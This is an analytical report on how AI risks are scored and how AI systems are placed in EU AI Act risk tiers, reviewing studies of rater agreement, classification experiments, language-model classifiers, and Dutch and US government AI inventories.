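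Multiplying the scores adds its own error by underrating rare catastrophes. Suppose each band on both scales covers values ten times as large as the band below. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has about ten times the expected harm of a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3, but its product is 5 and the other's is 6. With bands like these, the assessor should add the scores, because moving up one band means multiplying by ten. Adding gives 6 and 5, which ranks the two risks correctly.

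The colours can also be wrong. In a review of published matrices from the oil industry, JPT's *Risk management* found that most papers assigned colours inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Assessors also use little of the scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If likelihood and severity scores both followed that pattern independently, more than half of all risks would have a product of 9, 12 or 16.

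Assessors often have only a rough idea of numbers like the 9% and the 900, and a matrix can still help them separate a likely disaster from an unlikely nuisance. That makes it reasonable to use one for a first discussion, but not to treat 6 and 9 as measurements or to decide from them which of two middling risks to fix first. Cox concludes that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Assessors who do have estimates could also write them next to the score, so that readers could catch a case like A and B.

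### Scoring harm to rights

The calculations so far count people harmed, which suits injuries better than rights. Some legal scholars regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries that are either respected or violated, so they see little sense in scoring a violation. On this view, an employer that secretly reads its workers' private messages has wronged them even if nobody loses money or falls ill, and benefits to someone else cannot make up for it.

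In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) accept part of this objection. They reject any method that reduces rights to measurable damage, because it would ignore violations that cause no economic, physical or mental harm. But a yes-or-no test is little help to a company that has to assess how serious its effect on rights could be, as several EU laws now require.

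Their solution is to measure *interference*, which comes in degrees even if violation does not. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them through their living room window more still, and filming them in the toilet most of all. Judges already grade interference this way. In a 2020 privacy ruling, the EU's Court of Justice wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

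Malgieri and Santos propose three groups of criteria:

- what the law indicates, including how long an infringement lasts, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can reverse it
- how serious it seems to the people affected, to their communities and to society
- what it changes in people's lives, such as their income, time, health and relationships

Assessors rate each criterion low, medium or high, then judge the case as a whole without a formula. They assess likelihood afterwards, because they have to know what the interference is before asking how probable it is. The method makes assessors look at harms that a cost estimate would miss, but different assessors can weigh the criteria differently. Malgieri and Santos also concede that biased media coverage can distort how serious an infringement seems, and that before a product launches it is hard to know whom to ask.

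Gasiola and colleagues argue that rights and calculation are compatible. They read the AI Act as balancing interests in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh a system's possible harm to rights against its purpose, then weigh the remaining risk against the burden that regulation would place on companies and regulators. A full assessment requires estimates of the system's benefits, its expected risk without regulation, how much regulation would reduce that risk, and the burden of regulating. The right tier is the lowest one that leaves an acceptable risk.

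They add a rule to stop this from trading rights away. Lawmakers must consider severity before probability, and if a system affects the core of a right, the harm outweighs any purpose. Their main example is the ban on police using real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Outside its exceptions, the ban applies however unlikely harm is in a particular case.

This describes fairly well how lawmakers drew up their lists. To set a minimum severity, a legislature only has to decide that one practice is worse than another, without assigning a value to either. It works less well as a method for companies, for three reasons.

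Severity needs a unit, because the balancing step compares reductions in expected risk with the costs of regulation, and an assessor cannot multiply a rank by a probability or compare it with a sum in euros. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that court decisions gradually reveal how much weight judges give to different rights, much as economists infer values from people's choices. But a ranking alone does not show how much worse one harm is than another. If judges consistently treat mass surveillance as worse than a data leak, and a data leak as worse than an unwanted email, severities of 3, 2 and 1 fit their decisions, but so do 1,000, 2 and 1. A data leak that is certain to happen is a greater risk than a 1% chance of mass surveillance under the first set (2 against 0.03), but a smaller one under the second (2 against 10). To choose between the sets, researchers would need rulings on cases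 that differ only in the probabilities or amounts involved, and courts rarely get such cases.

The result of the severity-first rule also depends on how the event is defined. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health very slightly but add up to a large harm. A severity cut-off applied to each post would discard the harm before anyone estimated its probability, but a cut-off applied to a year of posts might not. The rule is therefore open to the same "risk hacking" as the others unless someone other than the company defines the event.

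Finally, the reply does not fully satisfy someone who sees rights as boundaries. Gasiola and colleagues allow a very low probability to move a system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one, a trade-off the objection rules out. They also interpret the Act's exemption for minor tasks as a step at which low probability can lower the tier. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exemption instead depends on whether the system performs one of four kinds of task.

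### How far assessors' ratings spread

In *Farsight*, the study of a tool for anticipating harms, raters assessing possible harms from many different products agreed on likelihood or severity only slightly more often than they would by chance. A more recent experiment gave specialists a narrower task in their own field.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide.

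The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.40 is a common minimum. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. On one factor, another measure of agreement was negative, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

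The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong rating matters most, and least about attention deficit disorder. Some were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, some said they put safety first, while others concentrated on keeping the person engaged or gave more weight to culture.

Low correlations can partly reflect the sample, because they fall when the items are all of similar quality, and leading chatbots may give similar answers. This cannot explain gaps of 1.69 points. In a matrix with a likelihood score of 3, a gap that size changes the product by about 5, which is more than the difference between Risk A and Risk B. Averaging the scores would hide such disagreements. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 2 because it might put off a patient and another gives it a 4 because it refers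 the patient to a crisis line, the average of 3 would represent neither view. However, the study had only three raters, and they saw single answers without a patient's history.

Assessors agree more when the scoring guide tells them what evidence to look for. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29, though in a risk matrix a one-level difference can change a rating from 6 to 9. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 to 0.73, depending on how much credit the researchers gave for near misses. The assessors disagreed most where a project described a safeguard in its documentation but provided no separate file to inspect.

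Language models that rate risk also agree less when a category calls for judgement. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used several models to judge risks in medical answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 to 0.71 for categories with recognisable wording, such as dosages or instructions to start a treatment. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which call for clinical judgement. Agreement on the overall risk score was 0.48, well below the level that supports even tentative conclusions.

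Clear instructions therefore help more with the part of a rating that an assessor can look up than with words such as "unlikely". Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently even after reading guidelines on what they meant. Assessors may still interpret "unlikely" in different ways even if their company's risk policy defines it.

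### Replacing judgement with indicators or money

Asking assessors for facts instead of estimates can reduce the spread. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 observable factors. To assess how likely a system is to discriminate, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested it for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often similar incidents have occurred. Factors such as the number of users and the sensitivity of the data raise the impact score.

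As a rule of thumb, each score starts at 1 and rises by one for every factor that applies. A system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable would score 4 for the impact of a leak. The assessor then calculates:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Two assessors who look up the same facts should get similar scores, and an auditor can check each one. But the formula still multiplies ordinal scores, so most of Cox's objections apply. Every factor counts equally, so a million users raise the risk as much as an unusually valuable dataset. If an assessor gives the controls 5 out of 5, the risk falls to zero, however severe the harm. Murphy and Matthews regard the rule as a starting point for expert judgement, and write that the framework still needs testing in real organisations.

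Such a test would need records of the factors for many systems, including harmless ones, and of any harm each system later caused. Without data on outcomes, nobody can tell which of the 64 factors matter. Some could even be misleading, such as the factor for incident frequency. A company with good monitoring will find more security incidents than one that hardly looks, so this factor would make the company with better monitoring seem riskier.

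The other approach is to estimate losses in money. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes how a company could do this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Staff estimate ranges for how often each kind of incident might happen and how much it might cost. A computer then draws random values from these ranges for thousands of simulated years and adds up the losses in each. The company can then set aside enough money to cover the losses in, for example, 95% of those years.

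This avoids the bands of a matrix and shows how uncertain the estimates are, but the summary figure can still hide a rare disaster. Suppose the only possible loss is a data leak that costs £500,000 and has a 4% chance of happening in a year. The expected loss is £20,000, but the amount that would cover losses in 95% of years is zero, because 96% of years have no leak. If the chance were 6%, that amount would be £500,000.

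The simulation also measures the company's losses, which may differ greatly from the harm to other people. If a false answer leaves a customer without electricity and she never complains, the supplier loses nothing. Huwyler acknowledges that the AI Act's concern with harm to society is distinct from a company's own exposure. To include harm to customers, the supplier would have to assign it a value, which raises the problem of units again.

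The largest obstacle is the lack of data on how often failures occur. Databases of software vulnerabilities do not record how often AI systems invent facts or treat people unfairly. Huwyler classified 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, of which 81 involved misuse and 36 unreliable outputs. Few involved bias or models becoming less accurate over time, probably because companies often do not disclose such failures. To turn the 36 unreliable outputs into a probability, an assessor would also need to know how many systems were in use, how often people relied on them and how many failures went unreported.

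## Whether practitioners can place a system in the right legal tier

A provider finds its system's tier under the AI Act mostly by answering questions about what the system is for, which other EU product laws cover it and whether an exemption applies, rather than by estimating likelihood and severity, on which assessors disagree so much. In the one experiment that compared people's answers to such questions, they often disagreed even about simple cases, although these questions should be easier to answer consistently than those about likelihood and severity.

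### Sixteen people and eight systems

That experiment used the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. No one appears to have published an equivalent test of the final text, so it is unknown how often independent assessors would now agree on a system's tier.

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Each participant first classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft Act, then classified four others with a decision tree, a chart of questions whose answers lead to a tier. The possible tiers were prohibited, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. The researchers rotated the systems so that eight people judged each one without the tree and eight with it.

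Four of the eight systems were meant to be obvious cases because the draft covered them: a spam filter, a chatbot, a system that recognises patients' emotions, and remote biometric identification of political protesters. The researchers took the other four from publications that described them as complicated. One of these measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push the driver to keep going, and another predicts whether an offender will reoffend.

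| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious systems | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement (alpha), obvious systems | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement (alpha), difficult systems | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All of these alphas are well below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The gain in accuracy is also small. Participants gave 32 answers about obvious systems under each condition, and 21 were correct without the tree and 23 with it. Everyone used the tree second, so practice alone could account for the difference.

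The answer key is also questionable. It puts the system that recognises patients' emotions in the high-risk tier, but nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree chose limited risk because they saw no significant threat to fundamental rights. Their answer may have been defensible under the draft Act, since Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the changes to Annex III in the adopted version.

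Participants probably agreed less on the difficult systems because of how the decision tree is designed. Its first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values, so users must make a judgement before they have established any facts. Most participants saw significant harm in a robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment, and some concluded that the Act would ban it because the children are a vulnerable group. Others saw no such harm and classified the robot as limited risk. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

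The test was harder than real classification in one respect, because participants had only one sentence about each system. Some asked for the system's purpose, output and data, which a provider would know. Participants also spent less than two minutes on each system on average, and a company deciding whether it can sell a product would presumably take longer.

### What confuses people who know their own system

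Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who did know their systems. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, built an online decision tree for the final Act and tried it on employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The tree's 11 questions cover whether the Act applies, the bans, the two routes into the high-risk tier, the exemption and the transparency duties. Users mostly pick from the Act's own lists, so they face fewer open questions about harm than in the earlier tree.

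The researchers watched 11 employees each use the tool to classify one of their own projects. The projects included software to detect fights in live video from train carriages and software to estimate the voltage in local power grids. Another 67 employees then used the tool alone. Half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions.

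Nine people said they had trouble with the question about other EU product laws and third-party conformity assessment. To answer it, an employee has to know whether any of 20 laws covers the product and, if so, whether that law requires an outside body to assess it. Few engineers know this for more than one or two laws.

The term "safety component" caused trouble partly because the Machinery Regulation defines it differently from the AI Act. An engineer used to the machinery definition could apply it and choose the wrong tier without noticing. In 2026, after this study, the EU clarified the AI Act's definition and moved machinery to its own law, which may have removed some of the difficulty.

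Some employees also misread the question about prohibited practices. They considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and this often led them to the wrong tier.

The study measured difficulty and confidence, not agreement between assessors. Each observed employee classified a different project, and the study did not report how many classifications were correct. Some of the 46 people in the larger group who reported no difficulty may have confidently chosen the wrong definition.

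### Unclear law and missing facts

Two studies by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, show how often outsiders cannot classify a system. The first, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), covered 106 systems that companies use in functions such as marketing, recruitment and accounting. Under the draft texts of the Act, 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. One system, about 1%, was possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

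The uncertainty varied greatly by department. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. One problem was that banks must by law look for money laundering, and appliedAI could not tell whether they do so "on behalf of" the police or other authorities. The drafts also differed. A tool that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation was probably high-risk under the Commission's version, but the Council's version excluded components used solely for cybersecurity.

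The later study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final Act to classify 628 German startups from descriptions on their websites. It could not classify 69 of them, or 11%. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the fall from 40% does not show that the law became clearer. For many of the 69, the website left out a fact the researchers needed. For example, one startup tracked people's movements in video, but its description did not state whether the system could also identify them.

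The legal tier of shift-planning software can depend on a single fact, which is the kind of data it uses. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a program that sets shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, whereas one that uses employees' characteristics could easily be high-risk. A website could describe both in the same way. A provider can check which data its own program uses, but it may have to classify the product again if a new version also uses, say, each worker's past performance.

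Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a machine will fail, is harder to classify, even when all the facts are known. The institute considers it lower-risk for ordinary factory machinery but potentially high-risk for critical infrastructure such as wind turbines. The provider would also have to decide whether the forecast protects people or only saves money on repairs. The 2023 study found that it is also hard to decide what counts as a component, because the software is often not part of the machine it monitors.

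The shares of unclear systems therefore overstate the problem for providers, who can find most of the missing facts by asking their own engineers. Providers still need an interpretation of the law, and the Siemens and TU Munich study suggests that people familiar with their own systems get stuck on that interpretation.

How companies classify a system when they remain unsure is also unknown. In 2023, appliedAI assumed they would choose the high-risk tier to be safe, while Gasiola and colleagues expect the opposite. Neither group tested its assumption. The choice could well depend on whether a company fears a fine more than the cost of compliance.

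### How many systems are high-risk

Before the Act became law, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute's 2026 figures look much higher. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be between 22.6% and 33.6%, depending on how many of the 69 unclassified startups were high-risk.

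The institute's figure cannot directly refute the Commission's estimate, though the institute concludes that the estimate does not apply to German AI startups. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted companies and gave each one the tier of its riskiest use. A startup with one high-risk medical tool and three harmless office tools therefore counts as high-risk, even though only a quarter of its products are.

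The 628 startups had 2,451 uses, or about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, 5.8% of all uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. If each had four uses and all were high-risk, the share would be about 23%. Either share is consistent with the headline figure of 25.4%, and the study does not give the overall split by use.

The sample is also unusual because the institute selected companies that have AI at their core. Ordinary businesses use many spam filters and search tools, which would lower the share across the whole economy.

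A different legal interpretation could raise or lower the figure. The institute ignored the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks because it had no official guidance on it at the time, so some of the 142 startups may not be high-risk. It also expected the EU's 2026 amendments to change deadlines but not the classification rules. However, the adopted regulation narrowed the product safety route, which could take more startups out of the high-risk tier.

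On the other hand, the Commission's draft guidelines could increase the number of startups with high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the draft counts a flexible product sold to every industry as high-risk unless the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses.

The study is still evidence that high-risk systems are common among companies that build AI products. It cannot show how many of those companies would classify their own systems as high-risk, because the researchers did the classifying.

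### Sorting the Act's requirements

People can disagree about the Act's text even when no particular product is involved. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements. Four raters sorted these by whether they addressed a risk specific to AI (such as biased training data), required a management process, or required documentation (such as the provider's contact details).

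The raters worked from a written codebook, which the team revised through repeated trials on 21 of the requirements until agreement was high enough. The raters then classified all 87. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs of raters and categories. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.69 overall. It was highest for documentation, at 0.73, and lowest for risks specific to AI, at 0.61.

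These figures are much better than those in the experiment with 16 people, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The raters sorted requirements rather than AI systems, into three categories their own team had designed. All four worked for the same employer and had backgrounds in AI engineering or research. They had already discussed almost a quarter of the requirements during the trials, which probably raised the scores.

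The result suggests that training and a tested codebook can produce fairly consistent readings of a legal text, but some disagreement remained where readers had to recognise a risk and not just a type of document. The researchers note that agreement among similar people does not prove that their interpretation is correct.

### Language models as classifiers

The appliedAI Institute for Europe used language models for its startup study because they can classify thousands of systems cheaply. One model searched the startups' websites and described each use. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then each assigned the use to a tier, and the majority choice was adopted. Two human reviewers checked the results.

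The models put 197 of the 559 startups (35%) in the high-risk tier. The reviewers moved 49 of these to the low-risk tier and six to the transparency tier, which left 142. They moved no startups into the high-risk tier.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that the models were 89.6% accurate, measured against the reviewers' final labels. But the reviewers saw the models' labels before deciding, which probably raised the figure, as seems to have happened when Rao and colleagues checked their risk catalogue. The institute did not report how often its two reviewers agreed before discussing a case. It said it avoided stricter methods because it wanted an exploratory overview.

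*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) compared a model's risk classifications with those of two of the researchers for 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. The researchers classified the uses by hand as unacceptable, high or low risk, and the model's answers matched theirs 85% of the time. A specialist in the Act then examined the other 15%.

Performance can vary greatly by tier. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had one language model write 339 short scenarios, each intended for a particular tier. They then gave a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, relevant articles of the Act and asked it to identify the tier. They measured two things. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels for a tier that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the scenarios in that tier that it finds. The *F1 score* combines them:

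F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tier | F1 score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 86% | 89% |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 82% | 88% |
| Limited risk | 0.65 | 51% | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 97% | 29% |

The model correctly identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. About half of the scenarios it labelled "limited" belonged to another tier. A company that relied on it would probably catch most of its high-risk systems but spend time on transparency duties that do not apply.

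Even the good scores may not carry over to real products. The prohibited scenarios were written to include explicit violations, and one scenario describes a hidden-audio system that nudges shoppers without their conscious awareness. Companies seldom describe their products in words so close to the Act's bans. The researchers also acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the labels.

The confusion between limited and minimal risk comes partly from the test itself. Davvetas and colleagues defined limited risk by the transparency duties in Article 50 and the data rules in Article 10, although Article 10 sets requirements for high-risk systems. Their prompt also told the model to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, which matter for almost any system but do not determine whether Article 50 applies. A newer model would probably score higher, but the answer key would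 still be flawed.

The idea that every system has exactly one tier is part of the problem. "Limited risk" is a label from the Commission's pyramid, not a term that the Act defines. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about the Act, and answers to a question about its risk categories scored 33 out of 48. The judge marked down one assistant for listing limited risk without explaining that it has no legal definition.

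Because a high-risk system can also have transparency duties, a test that accepts only one label per system will mark some correct answers wrong. The Siemens and TU Munich decision tree avoids this by using separate questions for high-risk status and transparency duties. Hanif and colleagues' answer key accepted two tiers for the robot for children with autism, but each participant could choose only one.

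### Whether examples and experts reduce error

Definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help among the 67 employees who used the Siemens and TU Munich tool to classify AI systems on their own. Only six people opened the expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire the group rated access to an expert above all other help. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that people value an expert highly when they need one and hardly at all otherwise. Links to the text of the law helped least.

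The researchers conclude that this support increased confidence and made classifications more consistent. They have some evidence of increased confidence from what users told them, but no evidence of greater consistency, because they did not compare people with and without examples or have several people classify the same system.

When participants in Hanif and colleagues' experiment classified systems without the tree, those with a legal background got 10 of 14 answers right on the obvious systems, compared with 11 of 18 for the others. The legal group's alpha on those systems was 0.51, against 0.27 for the others. On the difficult systems, the two groups' alphas were nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.16. There were too few participants for precise estimates, but a legal background seems to help more with applying a clear rule than with settling an unclear one.

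The decision tree helped people without a legal background agree on the obvious systems, raising their agreement (alpha) to 0.45. On the difficult systems, their agreement fell to −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Agreement among the legal participants fell on both kinds of system. A decision tree can make classification look objective even though its hardest question still depends on the user's opinion.

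An example can also mislead if the law has changed. The appliedAI Institute for Europe offers the 2023 classifications as a reference in its *Risk Classification Database*, but warns that they predate the exemption for minor tasks and may contain errors. The database still labels two examples of biometric authentication in customer service as high-risk. The final Act excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a bank that copied this label for a simple voice login would probably put it in too high a tier.

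Wrongly placing a system in the high-risk tier could be expensive. Research for the Commission's original impact assessment put the first-year cost of complying with the high-risk rules at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one product. Placing a system too low avoids that cost, at least until a regulator notices the error, but leaves the people affected by the system without the safeguards.

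The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines contain far more examples, and newer ones. Many come in pairs that differ in one respect. These pairs should help more than a list of labelled products because they show which fact to check. For shift-planning software, that fact is whether the program uses information about individual workers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people classify systems more accurately after reading the draft. Researchers could test this by repeating Hanif and colleagues' experiment with the final Act and fuller descriptions, and giving the examples to only half the participants.

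## How government bodies classify their own AI systems

When a government department classifies its own AI system, a higher risk tier means more work for its staff, whereas participants in a classification experiment are unaffected by the result. Governments publish far more about these choices than companies do, so their records are the best available evidence of how deployers classify their systems in practice.

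### The Dutch audit

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 70 Dutch central government organisations, which together listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

Many of the missing entries may not matter much. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer running. About two-thirds mainly improved internal work, such as turning speech into text. But the police had more systems than any other organisation (23), and AI that directly affected citizens was most common in inspection and enforcement.

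Dutch government organisations put most of their AI systems in the minimal-risk tier without a formal risk assessment, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). One organisation said it had provisionally put relatively simple AI and AI with no effect outside the organisation in the minimal tier, and advanced image and text processing in the limited tier. It expected to move some systems once it classified them properly. Because this method depends partly on how advanced the technology is, a simple model that helps decide who receives benefits could be put in a lower tier than it would be under the AI Act.

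For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set any goals. Without that knowledge, an organisation has little basis for estimating how likely the system is to fail.

The auditors concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, but did not show that anyone had acted on it. They relied on the organisations' own reports, supplemented by interviews at 11 of them, so they could not determine how many systems were in the wrong tier.

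A year later, in August 2025, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was insufficient and that this hampered oversight of high-risk applications, according to a summary in PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules, so any consequences for a wrong classification would also come later.

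### What the US inventory counts

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the 2025 total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, and the agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 41 agencies with entries. The other 15 presumably told the White House budget office, OMB, that they had nothing to list.

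OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies to submit an AI inventory, and it exempts most basic research. Agencies can report 20 common uses, such as summarising long reports, as a group unless they are high-impact. They can also withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, though not to avoid embarrassment.

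Each entry counts as one use, whether it is a prototype that nobody has tried or a tool that screens millions of people. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a version rebuilt from OMB's data file, lists 1,479 uses that had not yet reached deployment and 1,040 that were in full operation.

In that file, agencies also marked 110 uses as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", one of four possible answers to the question about impact. These uses are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, but the agency decided they did not meet the definition. They are not among the 445 uses classified as high-impact, although a search of the file for "high-impact" would return 555.

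| Agency | Uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

In 2024, under the older labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", the share was 16.5%. Part of the fall to 12.3% in 2025 comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425, so the fall alone does not show that standards loosened. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a NASA spokeswoman who attributed the rise to a change in how research projects are reported, not to more AI. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

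The 2024 baseline is also uncertain. Brookings counts 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses for that year, while MeriTalk reported 227 in the version released in December 2024. The number of top-tier uses grew by about a quarter from the Brookings figure, but almost doubled from MeriTalk's.

### Half of the high-impact uses are in one department

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 48% of all high-impact uses, and the VA, Justice and Homeland Security together account for 86%. Without the VA, the share of government AI uses classified as high-impact falls from 12% to 7%.

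The department's work is part of the explanation. It runs hospitals and decides on benefits, and Brookings found that 166 of its AI uses support health and medical services. NASA, by contrast, told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because of strict safety standards for human spaceflight.

The department's mission explains the gap between the VA and HHS much less well. HHS reported 89 health and medical uses, but neither of its two high-impact uses involves treating patients. Both check identity, one for adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children and the other in connection with eligibility for health programmes. HHS also funds research and regulates medicines, so its 89 uses may well be less directly involved in patient care than the VA's, but the inventory gives too little detail to tell.

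The VA may also apply the label more broadly. Its high-impact uses include a call-centre voice bot and software that detects unusual behaviour on a computer network, as well as a tool that summarises clinical records. One department's reading of the rule can change the government-wide total by more than half. If HHS labelled its uses at the VA's rate, it would have about 262 high-impact uses instead of two, and the total would rise from 445 to about 705.

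The concentration of high-impact tools at the VA shows where officials have accepted that the stricter duties apply. It doesn't show that veterans face half of the danger from federal AI, or that HHS is safe. The count of 215 also overstates how many VA tools are in use now. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 174 high-impact VA tools in development or operation, which suggests that the 215 include some the department has retired. Only 90 were fully deployed by April 2026.

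### Similar uses with different labels

DHS and HHS together account for about half of the 110 exclusions, which are AI uses that an agency presumed were high-impact but then decided were not. DHS had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 exclusions in its January 2026 inventory, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). HHS had two high-impact uses and 13 exclusions, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

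Comparing these uses with ones that other offices labelled high-impact gives a rough test of consistency. The first two exclusions in the table come from the January inventories. DHS made the third in July 2026, after OMB had compiled its file. HHS never presumed the fourth use to be high-impact.

| Task | Labelled high-impact | Not labelled high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling facts out of records | VA: summarises clinical data | HHS: extracts details about parents separated from their children |
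| Supporting enforcement | Customs and Border Protection (CBP): analyses social media for threats | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE): extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants |
| Confirming identity | HHS: checks adults who want to sponsor a child | CBP: lets travellers verify their identity on a mobile device |
| Scoring applicants | ICE: scores job applicants' résumés | HHS: makes a first cut at scoring essays for health-care scholarships |

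HHS has a reasonable case for how it classified the tool in the first row. Border officials send it notices about separated parents as free text, and the tool picks out set details so that staff can see which required facts, if any, are missing. HHS argues that this task is too narrow for the output to be a principal basis for a decision. The EU's draft guidelines treat the hypothetical CV organiser in much the same way. A clinical summary involves more choice about what to leave out, and a wrong one could directly affect treatment. However, HHS had classed the notice tool as safety-impacting a year earlier, and an error could make it harder to trace a child's parent.

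The classifications of the two DHS enforcement tools are harder to reconcile. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a CBP officer manually reviews what the social media tool finds, and the output is never the sole basis for action. CBP still labelled the tool high-impact, which fits OMB's wording, since "*a* principal basis" need not be the only one. ICE's tool, made by the data company Palantir, is called "Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement". DHS excluded it from the high-impact category because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", although an address can determine which homes officers visit.

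The department gave no reason for excluding the traveller identity-check app. Biometric Update notes that CBP's main systems for matching travellers' faces are high-impact. Travellers using an app on their own phones may have more choice than those at a border desk, which could justify a lower label, but CBP has not published its reasoning.

HHS put the scholarship tool in the upper tier in 2024, but may later have left it out because OMB changed its list of uses presumed to belong there. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared OMB's two memos in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found that the 2025 version dropped a wide range of education uses from the list, including tools that influence admissions, but kept access to education in the tier's definition. An official who checked only the list could therefore miss a use that the definition might cover.

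These public descriptions are short, and two tools with similar descriptions can work very differently. Four pairs are also not enough to establish an error rate, but they show that the public record often lacks the fact that would explain the difference.

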